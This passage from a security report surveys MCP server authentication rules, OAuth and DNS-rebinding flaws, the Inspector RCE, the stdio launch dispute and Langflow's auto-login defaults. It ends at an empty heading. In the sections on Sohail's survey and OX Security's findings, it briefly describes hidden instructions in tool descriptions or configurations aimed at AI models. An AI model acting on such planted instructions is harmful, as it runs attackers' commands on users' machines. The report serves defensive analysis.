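Many servers add a second login behind the first. Notion's MCP server, for example, gives the client a token to access the server and separately obtains another for Notion's API so it can act on the user's behalf. Zhou and colleagues found this arrangement on 81 of the 119 OAuth servers they examined closely.

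A fixed API key is much simpler, since the operator only has to hand out a string and check for it. In the same survey, 29% of servers used keys or other static tokens, and 30% used OAuth. Static tokens suit a server with one user or a few known ones, but they provide no standard way for strangers to log in and consent.

### Five versions in 20 months

| Version | Does a server need a login? | How a login should work |
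|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No rule | No rule |
| March 2025 | Optional | OAuth 2.1 with PKCE, and preferably Dynamic Client Registration |
| June 2025 | Optional | The server must identify its authorization server, and the client must state which server each token is for |
| November 2025 | Optional | Metadata documents become the recommended form of registration |
| July 2026 | Optional | Clients must check the issuer if they receive one, and Dynamic Client Registration is deprecated |

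The first version of MCP had no authorization mechanism, although an earlier draft had included an optional one, according to the security company IOActive (2025). Developers therefore began building servers before the protocol had a standard login. They had produced more than 4,800 server implementations by the time IOActive wrote about it in June 2025.

The March 2025 version let an MCP server act as its own authorization server, and its main example assumed this setup. As a result, many developers of small tools had to build a login system. In June the maintainers separated the two roles. Parecki (2025), who contributed to the change, wrote that MCP servers were "no longer responsible for issuing access tokens". A company could now use its existing login system for its MCP server.

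Client registration took longer to settle. The March 2025 rules of the Model Context Protocol recommended Dynamic Client Registration because an AI application can't know in advance which servers its users will want, and registering with each one by hand would be tedious. In November, Model Context Protocol (2025) reduced that recommendation from a SHOULD to a MAY and recommended metadata documents instead. These also let a client connect to a new server, but without creating a new registration at every authorization server.

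### Whether to require a login, and how

Several publications report that OAuth became mandatory for remote MCP servers, but they give different dates. Zhou and colleagues date the requirement to March 2025. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, dates it to June 2025, and the software company Hyrax (2026) dates it to November 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, said the July 2026 release candidate introduced the requirement.

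Since March 2025, the MCP specification has let operators decide whether to require a login, but it sets many absolute requirements for how a login must work if they do. The March 2025 version makes authorization OPTIONAL for MCP implementations and, further down the same page, specifies that implementations of authorization MUST use OAuth 2.1. The confusion arises when people quote only the second rule and conclude that every server needs OAuth.

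A server with no login complies with the authorization rules. A server that checks a fixed API key can also comply, because the rules state only that HTTP implementations with authorization SHOULD follow the OAuth procedure, which lets an operator with a good reason deviate from it.

Stack Overflow (2026) correctly describes authorization as optional but strongly recommended for remote servers. Almost all the rules tightened since March 2025 concern how a login works. These changes can make a server safer if its operator has added a login, but they don't affect servers without one.

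### The maintainers' reasons and the critics' reply

The maintainers don't seem to have published a full defence of optional login, but they have given some reasons for it. In April 2026 an automated security tool proposed adding authentication to one of the project's demonstration servers. A project member, olaservo, rejected the proposal on GitHub, writing that authentication was "intentionally left to the deployer" and that a built-in check would obscure the behaviour the example was meant to teach.

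Some servers don need a login. The OAuth rules don't suit a local server that the client launches, so the specification tells such servers to take any credentials from their environment. Stack Overflow gives the example of remote servers that only provide documentation, though it says they are a minority. Anthropic's *Lazy authentication for MCP servers* describes a mixed case, a shop where anyone can browse the catalogue but customers must log in to see their order history. The server lets a client connect, list all the tools and call the public ones, and asks for a login only when the client calls a protected tool.

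The effort of adding authorization also matters. The Model Context Protocol's July release notes report that developers spend most of their integration time on it. A mandatory login would have required that work from every developer who wanted to try a remote server, although the maintainers did not give this as a reason for keeping login optional.

The most direct criticism is *Exposed by Design*, by the independent security researcher Nicolás Padilla (2026). Padilla argues that logins are missing because the protocol was first used locally and because SDKs don't enforce authentication on servers open to the network. He compares this to the early history of Redis and Elasticsearch, and recommends that SDKs require OAuth by default for HTTP servers. Operators could still run an open server, but they would have to turn authentication off explicitly.

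This proposal answers most of the maintainers' arguments. Public catalogues and documentation are good reasons to permit servers without a login, but not to make them the default. The operator of a public catalogue could change one setting to turn login off. Olaservo's point about examples also supports the critics, since developers often copy examples.

If an SDK required OAuth by default, however, a new remote server wouldn't work until the developer had set up an authorization server, which the SDK can't provide and the developer has to run or rent. Many developers would probably look for the setting that turns authentication off. Redis avoided a similar problem with protected mode, which refuses outside callers only if the operator has made no choice about access. An MCP SDK could likewise refuse remote requests until the developer configures a login or declares the server public. This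 would not require a new version of the protocol.

### Flaws in servers that do have a login

Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one on every server. On 114 of them, anyone could register a client with any callback address. An attacker could register their own address and send someone a login link. If the victim consented, the authorization server would send the authorization code to the attacker.

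The next most common problem, found on 81 servers, was that the authorization server accepted logins without PKCE or with a weakened form of it, so an intercepted code could be enough to obtain a token. On 72 servers, the consent page did not show users where the code would go. Attackers could combine some of these flaws to take over an account. The researchers obtained nine entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

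The researchers tested only some OAuth servers, so the result does not mean that all of them are flawed. They began with 2,428 and kept the 1,118 that advertised Dynamic Client Registration, because they could not automate tests of the others. They then removed duplicates, servers that failed to respond properly, and 316 with strict company access controls. The most common flaw is in Dynamic Client Registration itself, so it was bound to be more frequent in this sample than among OAuth servers in general.

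The registration flaw also comes partly from the rules themselves. The March 2025 version recommended Dynamic Client Registration and required every callback address to be local or use HTTPS. An attacker's website can easily use HTTPS, so a server could follow both and still have the flaw. A metadata document makes this attack harder because the authorization server gets the list of permitted callback addresses from the client maker's website. An attacker could publish a different document but couldn't add an address to the client maker's.

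Unlike login, PKCE was mandatory for clients from March 2025, but many servers did not enforce it. The requirement gives little protection if the authorization server also accepts clients that leave PKCE out. Zhou and colleagues want the specification to require servers to enforce PKCE and restrict callback addresses. Both changes would improve existing logins, but the 3,233 servers in their survey that had no login would still lack one.

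### What July 2026 enforced and what it postponed

The main purpose of the breaking change in July 2026 was to make servers easier to scale. Under the old session system, later requests often had to reach the same machine. Now each request contains everything the server needs, so any copy of the server can answer it. Caitie McCaffrey, a core maintainer who works at Microsoft, told Arcade, which builds tools for AI agents, that figures from Microsoft's servers had motivated her to pursue the change.

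Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists nine major changes, and none concerns login. Removing sessions did not add a login requirement either, because clients with a token already had to send it with every request. The maintainers asked developers to rewrite a good deal of code, but not to decide who could call their servers.

The authorization changes are listed among the minor ones. The most important is the issuer check in step 5, which protects against a mix-up attack. An ordinary website offers a few ways to log in, but an MCP client may deal with a dozen authorization servers, and an attacker may run one of them. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* explains that the attacker only has to make the client attribute a response to the wrong server. The client then sends a code issued by a legitimate authorization server to the attacker's server to exchange for a token.

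If the honest server includes its issuer, the client can see that the code came from somewhere else. What the client must do depends on whether the authorization server it selected advertises support for `iss`:

| Support advertised? | `iss` in the response? | What the client must do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer |
| Yes | No | Reject the response |
| No | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer |
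| No | No | Proceed |

The last row keeps older authorization servers working but leaves their users exposed. An attacker can run a server that doesn't advertise support, and if the honest server doesn't send `iss`, the client has nothing to compare and proceeds. The new check therefore depends on authorization servers sending `iss`, which they SHOULD do but don't have to.

The maintainers plan to close this gap. Model Context Protocol (2026) said in its release candidate announcement that it would expect clients to reject responses without an issuer in a future version, and urged authorization servers to start sending one now. Some already do. Duende Software (2026), which makes a widely used authorization server, told customers that its product sends the issuer by default, so most would not need to do anything.

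Another change requires clients to keep the credentials from each authorization server separate. If an MCP server moves to a new authorization server, the client must register again instead of reusing its old ID. This reduces the chance that the client will send credentials to the wrong party.

The maintainers also postponed the removal of Dynamic Client Registration. It is now deprecated but still works with authorization servers that don't support metadata documents, and the new twelve-month policy means it can't be removed before late July 2027. Until then, a server can keep using it and still comply with the current version, even though it is the registration method behind the most common flaw that Zhou and colleagues found.

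### Uptake since July

Within days of the new version's release, cloud platforms, SDK makers and tool vendors had announced support for it or released working versions, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP*. Anthropic began adding support across its Claude products on the day of the release. Cloudflare's library for building agents supported the new version from the first day too, so customers such as Sentry and Linear could adopt it.

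Use of MCP was growing very fast at the same time. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reported that by August, ChatGPT users were making 98 times as many MCP tool calls as in January. Daily MCP users at the cloud platform Railway grew by more than 500% between July and August. But these figures cover all versions of MCP, and the growth began before the revision came out.

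Nobody seems to have published the share of servers that run the July 2026 version. In November, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) warned that older servers might not have kept up. This is plausible, since operators were slow to update servers in the earlier migrations. New SDKs also work with older servers, so an operator may see no immediate reason to upgrade.

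The developer Jan Brennenstuhl maintains a public dataset that may be the best source for tracking the new login rules. Brennenstuhl's *Agent authorization, on the record* compares 39 public servers, including those of Airtable, Asana and Atlassian, with 23 requirements from the July 2026 version. Each entry is dated, so repeated checks could eventually show which requirements operators adopt first. By early November the dataset had observations for 611 of the 897 server-requirement pairs. Most of the servers belong to well-known companies, so even a complete dataset would reveal little about forgotten test servers.

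### Five counts that don't form a trend

The available surveys of remote servers give these shares:

| Survey | Servers counted | Condition | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, published May 2026 | 7,973 found through internet search engines | Tools available without authentication | 40.55% |
| Padilla, 21 July 2026 | 464 from eleven sources | Tools available without a credential | 22.8% |
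| Padilla, all of July 2026 | 414 selected for security tests | No OAuth | 91.8% |
| Sohail, published September 2026 | 76 reachable servers from two registries | Tools listed without authentication | 9.2% |
| Aleinikov, December 2026 | 8,774 from a server directory | No authentication | 53% |

The last figure comes from Aleinikov (2026), in *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)*. The differences between rows don't justify concluding that MCP servers became less secure in the second half of 2026 (first and last rows) or that their security improved rapidly (first two rows).

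Padilla's 91.8% is the easiest figure to misread. It counts every server without OAuth, including those that require an API key or another fixed token. Padilla later calls it the rate of "unauthenticated servers", which is a narrower category. If Zhou and colleagues had counted Padilla's way, the same data would have given them 69.55%.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from how Padilla chose the servers. The security tests excluded any server that answered the first contact with an authentication error. Servers with OAuth normally respond that way, so the sample left out most servers with a working login. The 22.8% figure is closer to what Zhou and colleagues measured, but it has the same bias. If Padilla had included the servers that returned an authentication error, the share without any login would have been even lower.

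The study's count of potentially dangerous tools is more useful than its overall percentage. Padilla found 687 tools that required no login and appeared able to run system commands. The count relied partly on names such as `run_command`, so some of the tools may have been harmless or restricted in other ways. But an open tool that does run system commands could give an outsider control of the machine.

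Where a server is hosted also affects the result. Sohail tried to contact 150 servers listed by Smithery, a company that hosts MCP servers, and 29 from the official registry. All 56 that responded from Smithery's list were on the company's platform, which puts an OAuth login in front of every server. None was open, although three failed to connect properly. Of the 20 other servers that responded, seven were open. The overall share of open servers, 9.2%, therefore depends heavily on how many Smithery servers were in the sample.

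Sohail cautions that developers who choose Smithery might have been more careful anyway, so the comparison does not precisely measure the platform's effect. But a login that the host applies to every server also covers developers who would never have added one. The study's measurement date of June 2025 is probably wrong because the official registry did not open until that September, so the measurements can't serve as a reliable starting point for a trend.

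Duplicates and short-lived servers also complicate these surveys. Zhou and colleagues found that 387 of the 1,118 servers that advertised Dynamic Client Registration were redundant, for example because several addresses led to the same service. One company with many copies can therefore greatly affect the share. In Padilla's survey, 193 of the 464 servers found on 21 July were gone three days later. Two surveys a few months apart may have hardly any servers in common, even if they use the same method.

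Some servers also look less protected than they are. Under Anthropic's lazy authentication, a scanner can list all the tools without logging in, but the server still requires a login to use the sensitive ones. A survey that only checks whether it can list the tools may count such a server as open. But requiring a login for the whole server, Sohail points out, prevents outsiders from checking the tool descriptions for hidden instructions aimed at the AI model. Sohail's scanner could inspect only the seven open servers.

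To establish a trend, a researcher would have to repeat one survey with the same sources and definition, and report both the share and the number of servers that require no login. Counting calls as well as servers would help. Large companies probably receive most MCP traffic and usually require a login, so the share of calls that need no login could be far below the share of servers that need none. Similarly, the share of page loads that were encrypted was once higher than the share of websites that were.

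### Login in the Agent2Agent protocol

Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025, lets AI agents from different makers pass tasks to one another. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes what it can do and which login methods it accepts, such as API keys or OAuth. The agent has to check each request against the login requirements it declares, but it doesn't have to declare any. An agent that accepts requests from anyone can therefore comply with the protocol, just as an MCP server that requires no login can comply with MCP.

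The two protocols differ more in how a caller gets its credentials. MCP specifies the whole procedure, including how an unknown client can register, while Agent2Agent leaves the caller to obtain credentials outside the protocol. Agent2Agent's approach keeps anonymous registration out of the standard but makes it harder for unknown clients to connect automatically. Zhou and colleagues expect MCP's approach to authentication to influence Agent2Agent, and leave the question of whether the same flaws appear there to future research.

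## Local MCP servers: rebinding protection and program launching

A missing login also matters on MCP servers that listen only on the user's own machine, because a website can reach them through the user's browser. The official SDKs did not block this by default for about the first year of the protocol. The TypeScript and Python SDKs changed that default in December 2025, and their maintainers recorded the old one as a vulnerability. In 2026 the security company OX Security objected to another behaviour of local servers, where the client starts a program named in a configuration entry. The maintainers regard this behaviour as expected and have kept it.

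### How a server can recognize a website's request

Suppose a developer runs an MCP server at `localhost:3000`, then opens a page on `evil.example`. A script on the page can send a request directly to `localhost:3000`. The browser normally adds an `Origin` header that names `evil.example`, so a server that checks the header can refuse the request. If the server doesn't check, the same-origin policy stops the script from reading the reply, but the server may already have run a tool by then.

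DNS rebinding gets around the same-origin policy by pointing an attacker's domain, such as `evil.example`, at the developer's machine. The best defence is to check the `Host` header, which contains the name the browser was trying to reach. In a rebound request, that name is `evil.example` instead of `localhost`. OSV's *GHSA-89vp-x53w-74fx* (2026), an advisory for MCP's Rust SDK, notes that the attacker's script can't change this header. `Origin` is less dependable because browsers can leave it out of requests to what they consider the same website. The Python SDK accepts requests without an `Origin` for this reason, according to Model Context Protocol's *transport_security*.

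A server with no login therefore needs both checks, although the MCP specification requires only the one on `Origin`.

### The 2025 flaw in MCP Inspector

MCP Inspector is the project's official tool for testing servers. It has a web page that the developer opens in a browser and a proxy, a local program that starts MCP servers and relays messages to them. Tenable, a security company, found that before version 0.14.1 the proxy listened on all network interfaces, accepted requests from any website and required no login. Kraishan later traced most of the exposure in public MCP servers to the same three settings. They were especially dangerous in Inspector because the proxy started any program specified in a request. A malicious website could therefore take over a developer's computer as soon as the developer visited the site.

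Some developers may not have realized that the proxy was running. Lumelsky (2025) explained in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* that the Python SDK's quickstart guide encouraged them to use a command that launched it in the background. Lumelsky also found copies of Inspector that were open to the internet.

Anthropic received the first report of the flaw on 26 March 2025 and another from Lumelsky's company, Oligo Security, on 18 April. The flaw entered the public vulnerability catalogue as CVE-2025-49596 on 13 June, about eleven weeks after the first report, according to Wiz's *CVE-2025-49596*. It scored 9.4 out of 10 for severity.

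Version 0.14.1 reversed all three settings. The proxy now listens only on localhost, trusts only Inspector's own page and requires a token, which Inspector displays when it starts. Developers can turn the token off only through a setting called `DANGEROUSLY_OMIT_AUTH`. They mostly run Inspector by hand for testing, so stricter defaults were unlikely to interrupt a service that other people relied on.

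### When the SDKs caught up with the specification

MCP did not originally include the rule on `Origin`. An early copy of MCP's launch text describes the HTTP transport without it, as does a later MCP draft. The current copy of the launch text, Model Context Protocol (2024), contains the rule, so the maintainers must have added it later. The rule was in MCP by June 2025, when Model Context Protocol (2025) required servers to validate the header on every incoming connection.

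The TypeScript SDK added DNS rebinding checks in version 1.13.3, around the middle of 2025, according to Model Context Protocol's *Releases*. The Python SDK had a similar option by June. Both SDKs left the protection off by default. GitHub's *Implement DNS Rebinding Protections per spec*, the proposal for the TypeScript change, told developers to enable it on local servers and gave backwards compatibility as the reason for the default.

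Compatibility was a real problem because the library can't determine which hostnames a server should accept. A company might run its server at `mcp.example.com` or behind a proxy that uses another name. In the Python SDK, a server with the checks on and an empty list of permitted names refuses every request. The maintainers eventually avoided this by turning the checks on only for servers that listen on localhost, where the permitted names are predictable.

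They published advisories for both SDKs on 2 December 2025. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) describes the TypeScript flaw, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-66416* (2025) describes the Python one. Both advisories warn that a website could use the tools of an HTTP server running on localhost without a login, acting on the user's behalf. Servers that communicate over stdio are unaffected. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-66414 Detail* lists the TypeScript flaw under "Insecure Default Initialization of Resource", so the default itself counted as the vulnerability.

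Advisories for four other official SDKs followed over the next eight months:

| SDK | Fixed version | Advisory | Servers with the protection on by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 1.24.0 | 2 December 2025 | Localhost servers built with one helper function |
| Python | 1.23.0 | 2 December 2025 | Localhost servers built with the FastMCP interface |
| Go | 1.4.0 | 1 April 2026 | Localhost servers built with either standard HTTP handler |
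| Java | 1.0.0 | 7 April 2026 | Unclear |
| Rust | 1.4.0 | 6 May 2026 | All servers that use the Streamable HTTP transport |
| Ruby | 0.23.0 | 29 July 2026 | Not specified |

The Go details come from GitLab's *CVE-2026-34742* (2026) and the Ruby details from OSV's *CVE-2026-63118* (2026). The fixed Rust version came out on 9 April, before its advisory.

Java may not belong in the list of default changes. GCVE's *GHSA-8JXR-PR72-R468* (2026) acknowledges that the SDK violated the specification by not checking `Origin` before version 1.0.0, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-35568* (2026) lists that version as the fix. But the check that Kehrlann proposed in February did nothing unless a developer supplied a validator. If the release kept that behaviour, Java developers who upgraded still had to supply one to be protected.

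During the long gap between the first and last advisories, anyone who had read the December advisories could have tried the same attack on servers built with the other SDKs. The Model Context Protocol project now asks maintainers who receive a report about one SDK to check whether the others have the same flaw, so that they can release fixes and advisories together. This policy may be newer than the December advisories.

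Even so, the main SDKs changed quickly by the standards of the earlier migrations. They turned rebinding protection on by default about half a year after adding it as an option, compared with 40 months for Amazon's first machine image and 52 months for Chrome's cookies. The advisories mention no actual attacks, so an incident does not seem to have forced the change. The Inspector flaw may have encouraged the maintainers to add the option, but the only evidence for this is that the option appeared at about the same time.

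### Servers that the fixes leave out

The TypeScript fix automatically protects only servers that call `createMcpExpressApp()`, which sets up the Express web framework with the check included. Developers who set up Express themselves have to add the check to their code after installing version 1.24.0, because upgrading alone does not protect their servers. The SDK's instructions in mid-2025 showed developers how to set up Express themselves, so many existing servers are probably in this group.

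Python developers who use FastMCP, a simple interface within the SDK, only have to upgrade. Those who build a server from the SDK's lower-level parts have to supply security settings. According to the current documentation, these parts still leave the protection off by default, again for backwards compatibility.

Servers that listen on all network interfaces also don't get the automatic rebinding protection in the TypeScript and Python SDKs, which applies only to servers set to listen on localhost. Listening on all interfaces is riskier, and a website can still reach such a server through a browser on the same machine.

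The Rust SDK has a stricter default that covers these servers too. It rejects any request whose `Host` header names something other than the local machine, whatever address the server listens on. The operator of a public server has to list its hostnames or turn the check off. Upgrading without reading the release notes could therefore cause an outage.

When the Rust SDK's advisory appeared, the SDK still had no `Origin` check, which its maintainers regarded as an extra layer to add later. They were right that checking `Host` is enough to stop rebinding, but it doesn't stop a direct request to `localhost:3000`, because that request has a valid `Host`. The Go SDK had the same weakness. OSV's *GHSA-89xv-2j6f-qhc8* (2026) reported in March that the Go SDK's servers accepted requests from other websites without checking `Origin` or requiring the right content type, and that servers without sessions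 were especially exposed.

MCP's July 2026 version removed sessions for everyone, but it also made several special headers mandatory. A browser needs permission from another website's server before it can send that server a request with such headers. Even without sessions, this should block most direct requests, as long as the server doesn't grant permission to everyone. It won't stop rebinding, because the browser then treats the two sites as one. A server that supports the oldest clients may also accept requests without one of the new headers.

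Makers of other MCP software face the same choice. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects AI applications to databases, offered no way to restrict the `Host` header before version 0.25.0. That version added a setting for this, but both it and the matching `Origin` setting allow everything unless the operator changes them. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-11624*, these defaults were meant to avoid "breaking existing setups", and the server prints a warning at startup if either setting allows everything. Averlon's *CVE-2026-11624* rates the flaw's severity at 9.4. MCP Framework, another way to build servers, also accepts every website unless the developer lists the permitted ones.

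### The missing data on upgrades

Nobody seems to have published figures on how quickly projects moved to the fixed versions. Tenable reported more than 38,000 weekly downloads of Inspector in 2025 but did not separate old versions from new ones. SDK download counts are no better a guide, since they include projects that use only stdio.

Even download counts by version would be hard to interpret. Automated build systems may download the same version thousands of times, while a server installed in 2025 and never updated doesn't appear in new downloads. A TypeScript project can also use version 1.24.0 without adding the check. A better survey would install popular local servers, send each a request with a false `Host` header and count how many refuse it. Repeating this every few months would show whether the share without protection was falling.

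The earlier migrations suggest that the share of insecure servers will fall slowly on machines that someone has to update manually. Developers may reinstall their tools more often than companies replace cloud machines, which would make the decline faster. But updates alone won't bring the share close to zero, because some servers also need new code or settings.

### What browser restrictions add

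Chrome's Local Network Access prompt protects many servers that nobody has updated. It reached users in October 2025, before the TypeScript and Python fixes, and required no server changes. Developers who used Inspector earlier that year did not have this protection. Lumelsky wrote in June that websites could still reach local programs through the address 0.0.0.0 in Chromium-based browsers and Firefox.

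An outdated server is still exposed if its owner uses Safari, which had no such prompt as of July 2026, or approves a malicious website.

A browser can't stop other machines on the same network from contacting a server directly. This mainly affects servers that listen on all interfaces, which the TypeScript and Python fixes also don't cover. Requiring a login would protect these servers far more than checking headers, because an attacker who doesn't use a browser can put anything in the `Host` and `Origin` headers.

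### The dispute over starting programs

Many local servers use stdio and have no network port to attack. To add one, a user puts an entry in the client's configuration that names a program and its arguments, and the client starts that program. Cantina, a security firm, found that the Python SDK passes this entry directly to the function that creates a new process. The entry should name an MCP server, but it can name any program on the machine.

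OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls this a critical vulnerability in MCP's design. The company argues that developers who use the official SDKs unknowingly inherit the danger. If an application lets an outsider influence the configuration entry, the outsider can choose which program runs. OX reported ten affected products, three of which had been patched by the time it published. It also said it had run commands on six live platforms.

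The affected products include web-based tools for building AI applications, some of which let visitors add an MCP server without logging in. OX also found problems in coding tools such as Cursor and VS Code, where hidden instructions to the AI model might change the configuration. Windsurf was the only one of these coding tools where the attack required no action from the user. Nine of the eleven MCP server directories that OX tested accepted a harmless trial entry standing in for a malicious server.

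OX wants the official SDKs to start only programs on a list of permitted commands, or only those described in a manifest, a file that declares in advance what a server runs. OX says that it repeatedly recommended fixing the underlying cause and that Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour "expected". According to OX, Anthropic considers the way stdio starts programs a secure default and holds developers responsible for checking what goes into the configuration.

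The MCP maintainers explain in their security policy that the client and a stdio server may run with the same privileges on the same machine. Anyone who runs a malicious server lets it execute whatever code it contains, and a client can do anything with a server it started. The SDK therefore doesn't try to protect either from the other, and its stdio transport "is not a sandbox". Anyone who wants to run a server with fewer privileges has to provide the isolation. The maintainers do treat a flaw as a vulnerability if someone can reach the affected code over a remote transport or use the flaw to escape a sandbox.

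This passage is mainly about clients and servers that attack each other, so it does not fully answer OX, whose most serious cases involve an outsider who should not have been able to choose the program. But the same reasoning applies, because starting a program the user chose gives it no power the user didn't intend, and an application that lets outsiders choose the program has its own flaw.

### Would a list of permitted commands help?

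OX's findings give reason to doubt the simpler of its proposed fixes, a list of permitted commands. Upsonic, one of the ten products OX covered, already had such a list, and OX got around it through the arguments to `npx` and `npm`, the standard tools for downloading and running JavaScript packages. Many local MCP servers start through `npx`, so leaving it off the list would break many legitimate servers, but including it permits almost anything unless the list also restricts the arguments.

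A manifest that specified the exact package and arguments would be safer, but somebody would still have to decide which manifests to trust. The directories that accepted OX's trial entry have not shown that they can make that decision. Companies that write their own internal servers would also need a way to approve them.

The headline figures overstate the danger. OX counts more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. An application that uses the SDK is exposed in the way OX describes only if untrusted input can reach the configuration, and download counts do not show whether it can. A public HTTP server is also not vulnerable just because its SDK can start programs.

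OX is still right that leaving the check to each application has worked badly. It found the same mistake in many products, much as researchers kept finding open databases whose operators had never added a password, and fixing those products doesn't stop other developers from making the mistake in new ones.

### Why the maintainers changed one default and kept the other

The specification already made the `Origin` check mandatory, so an SDK that skipped it violated the project's own rules. But the specification for stdio specifies that the client starts the server as a subprocess, so OX was asking the maintainers to change the specified behaviour.

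The changes also differ in what they would break. Hardly anyone wants an unknown website to control a program on their machine, and most developers running a server on localhost would never notice the `Host` check. The stdio transport exists to start programs, so restricting that would affect every user who has added a local server. The maintainers left even rebinding protection off until they had found a version that did not break most existing deployments.

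The maintainers still let Inspector start programs when its user asks, but they treat starting them for anyone else as a flaw. The official record, OSV's *CVE-2025-49596*, describes the flaw as a lack of authentication, and the fix made sure that the request came from the user. A similar fix could work for OX's web-based cases, because requiring a login and letting only administrators add stdio servers would shut out strangers. That would not help when a coding tool's AI model edits the configuration while the real user is logged in. The client would then have to show the user the new command and wait for approval before running it.

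A vendor's defence of a default doesn't always last. Amazon called the first version of its metadata service "fully secure" on the day it released the replacement. MCP's security group covers process isolation for stdio, according to Model Context Protocol, so the maintainers could still recommend or build safer ways to run local servers. A change to the clients seems more likely than a ban in the SDKs, since each client maker can add a confirmation step without breaking existing configuration entries.

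## Agent programs shipped without a login: Langflow and OpenClaw

A product can let strangers in regardless of what a protocol requires, because people also reach it through web pages and interfaces that the protocol doesn't cover. Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents, signed in every visitor as an administrator by default until 22 October 2026, and attackers were exploiting this by August. OpenClaw, a personal assistant first called Clawdbot, already had safer defaults in January 2026, and its developers tightened them around the time of the first widely reported warnings.

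### Automatic login in Langflow

Langflow users build an agent by connecting components, such as a language model and a database, in a visual editor. The result is called a flow. Other programs can run flows through Langflow's API, and AI applications can call them as MCP tools. A component can contain Python code, which Langflow runs on the server.

Langflow 0.5 introduced a new login system with a setting called `LANGFLOW_AUTO_LOGIN`, which was on by default, according to Langflow's *Sign up and Sign in*. With this setting on, the editor signs in every visitor as the superuser, the account that controls the whole installation, without asking for a password. This suits someone trying Langflow alone on a laptop, who can start building without creating an account.

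On a server open to the internet, the same setting lets anyone who finds the server act as a superuser. A superuser can read and change flows, create API keys and run code, since Langflow is built to run it. IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, described a login address that gave any caller a superuser token valid for 365 days. A copy on a laptop was also at some risk, because Langflow accepted requests from any website by default, and a malicious page could have stolen a token through the user's browser.

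### A login for the API, but not for the editor

Langflow's developers secured the API about a year before the editor:

| Version | Editor, by default | API, by default |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1.5 | Open | Open |
| 1.5 (July 2025) | Open | Open, but operators can require a key |
| 1.6 (October 2025) | Open | Key required |
| 1.13 (October 2026) | Password required | Key or session token required |

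The first three rows come from *API keys and authentication* in Langflow's version 1.9 documentation. Developers were discussing the API change by 12 June 2025, in Langflow's *feat(auth): update AUTO_LOGIN authentication to enforce API key or JWT requirement* (2025). They left the change off in version 1.5 so that upgrading wouldn't break anything, then turned it on in 1.6.

The API key did little to keep strangers out while the editor required no login, because anyone who could reach the editor became the superuser and could create a key there.

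Some other defaults changed sooner. Since version 1.9.3, the component that sends web requests has blocked access to private networks and cloud metadata services unless the operator allows it. This prevents the kind of request that exposes cloud credentials.

### Attacks and incomplete fixes

In May 2025, Censys' *May 7 Advisory* reported on a flaw that let outsiders run code on Langflow servers without logging in. Censys, which scans the internet, found 1,156 exposed servers. About 31% ran a vulnerable version, 25% ran a patched one, and the rest did not show their version. The patch fixed only this flaw, and a patched server still signed in every visitor as the superuser unless its operator had turned off that default.

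Tenable's *Langflow Unauthenticated Access* (2026), a test for the company's vulnerability scanner published on 2 April, flagged automatic login itself as critical. Langflow's documentation for version 1.9, released that month, told operators to turn the setting off and never to expose Langflow directly to the internet. It also said that a future release would change the default.

On 2 July IBM (2026) reported that an outsider could combine automatic login with another function to run code on any default Langflow installation, and recommended version 1.10.1 as the fix. By 4 August the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added this vulnerability to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to the dates in CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) and later press coverage. It was the sixth Langflow flaw on the list.

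Turning automatic login off did not always work either. Up to version 1.10.1, Langflow created a superuser account with the same built-in password in every installation. It was supposed to delete this account when an operator required a login, but *Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability* reports that it failed to if anyone had already used automatic login. Operators who followed the advice could therefore still have an account that strangers could log in to. IBM (2026) announced a fix for the built-in credentials on 14 July.

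Attackers also exploited flaws that a login could not protect against. On servers running versions before 1.7.1, one flaw let outsiders read the key that Langflow uses to sign login tokens. CrowdSec, a security company, saw 275 internet addresses try to exploit it in the last two weeks of August. On 1 September, *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks on another flaw.

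The number of exposed servers had meanwhile grown. Daily Security Review's *Langflow CVE-2026-5027* gives a 2026 Censys count of about 7,000, six times the figure for May 2025. The University of Georgia's *Langflow flaw* reports more than 74,000, a figure from the security company ProCircular. Censys's figure seems safer to use because it comes from the company's own scans and is easier to compare with the 2025 count. Neither 2026 figure shows how many servers had automatic login on.

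### IBM's October bulletin and version 1.13

IBM's bulletin of 28 October 2026 covered four flaws affecting every Langflow version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that two of them required no account and scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. IBM described one flaw as "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control". According to Trent's *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (2026), earlier fixes had made the superuser token expire sooner, but Langflow still gave a token to anyone who requested one.

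An attacker with such a token could use Langflow's MCP tools to run code on the server. If MCP had required a login, Langflow would have had to refuse MCP requests without credentials. But it would still have given valid credentials to strangers, who could also have used the editor.

Langflow turned automatic login off by default in version 1.13, released six days before the bulletin. The release notes list this as a breaking change that applies to the official Python packages, Docker images and source archives. Version 1.12.8, released the same day, still had automatic login on, although its developers had written in the code that the setting "should only be used in development environments."

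As of 2 November, the 1.12 series had no corrected version, and IBM offered no workaround. To get the fix, operators had to upgrade to 1.13 and accept its other breaking changes, including the removal of components for Chroma, a database many flows may have used. IBM also did not say whether a 1.12.8 server with automatic login turned off was safe. The attack Trent describes would presumably fail at the first step on such a server, but operators could not be sure there was no other route.

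### What an upgrade leaves behind

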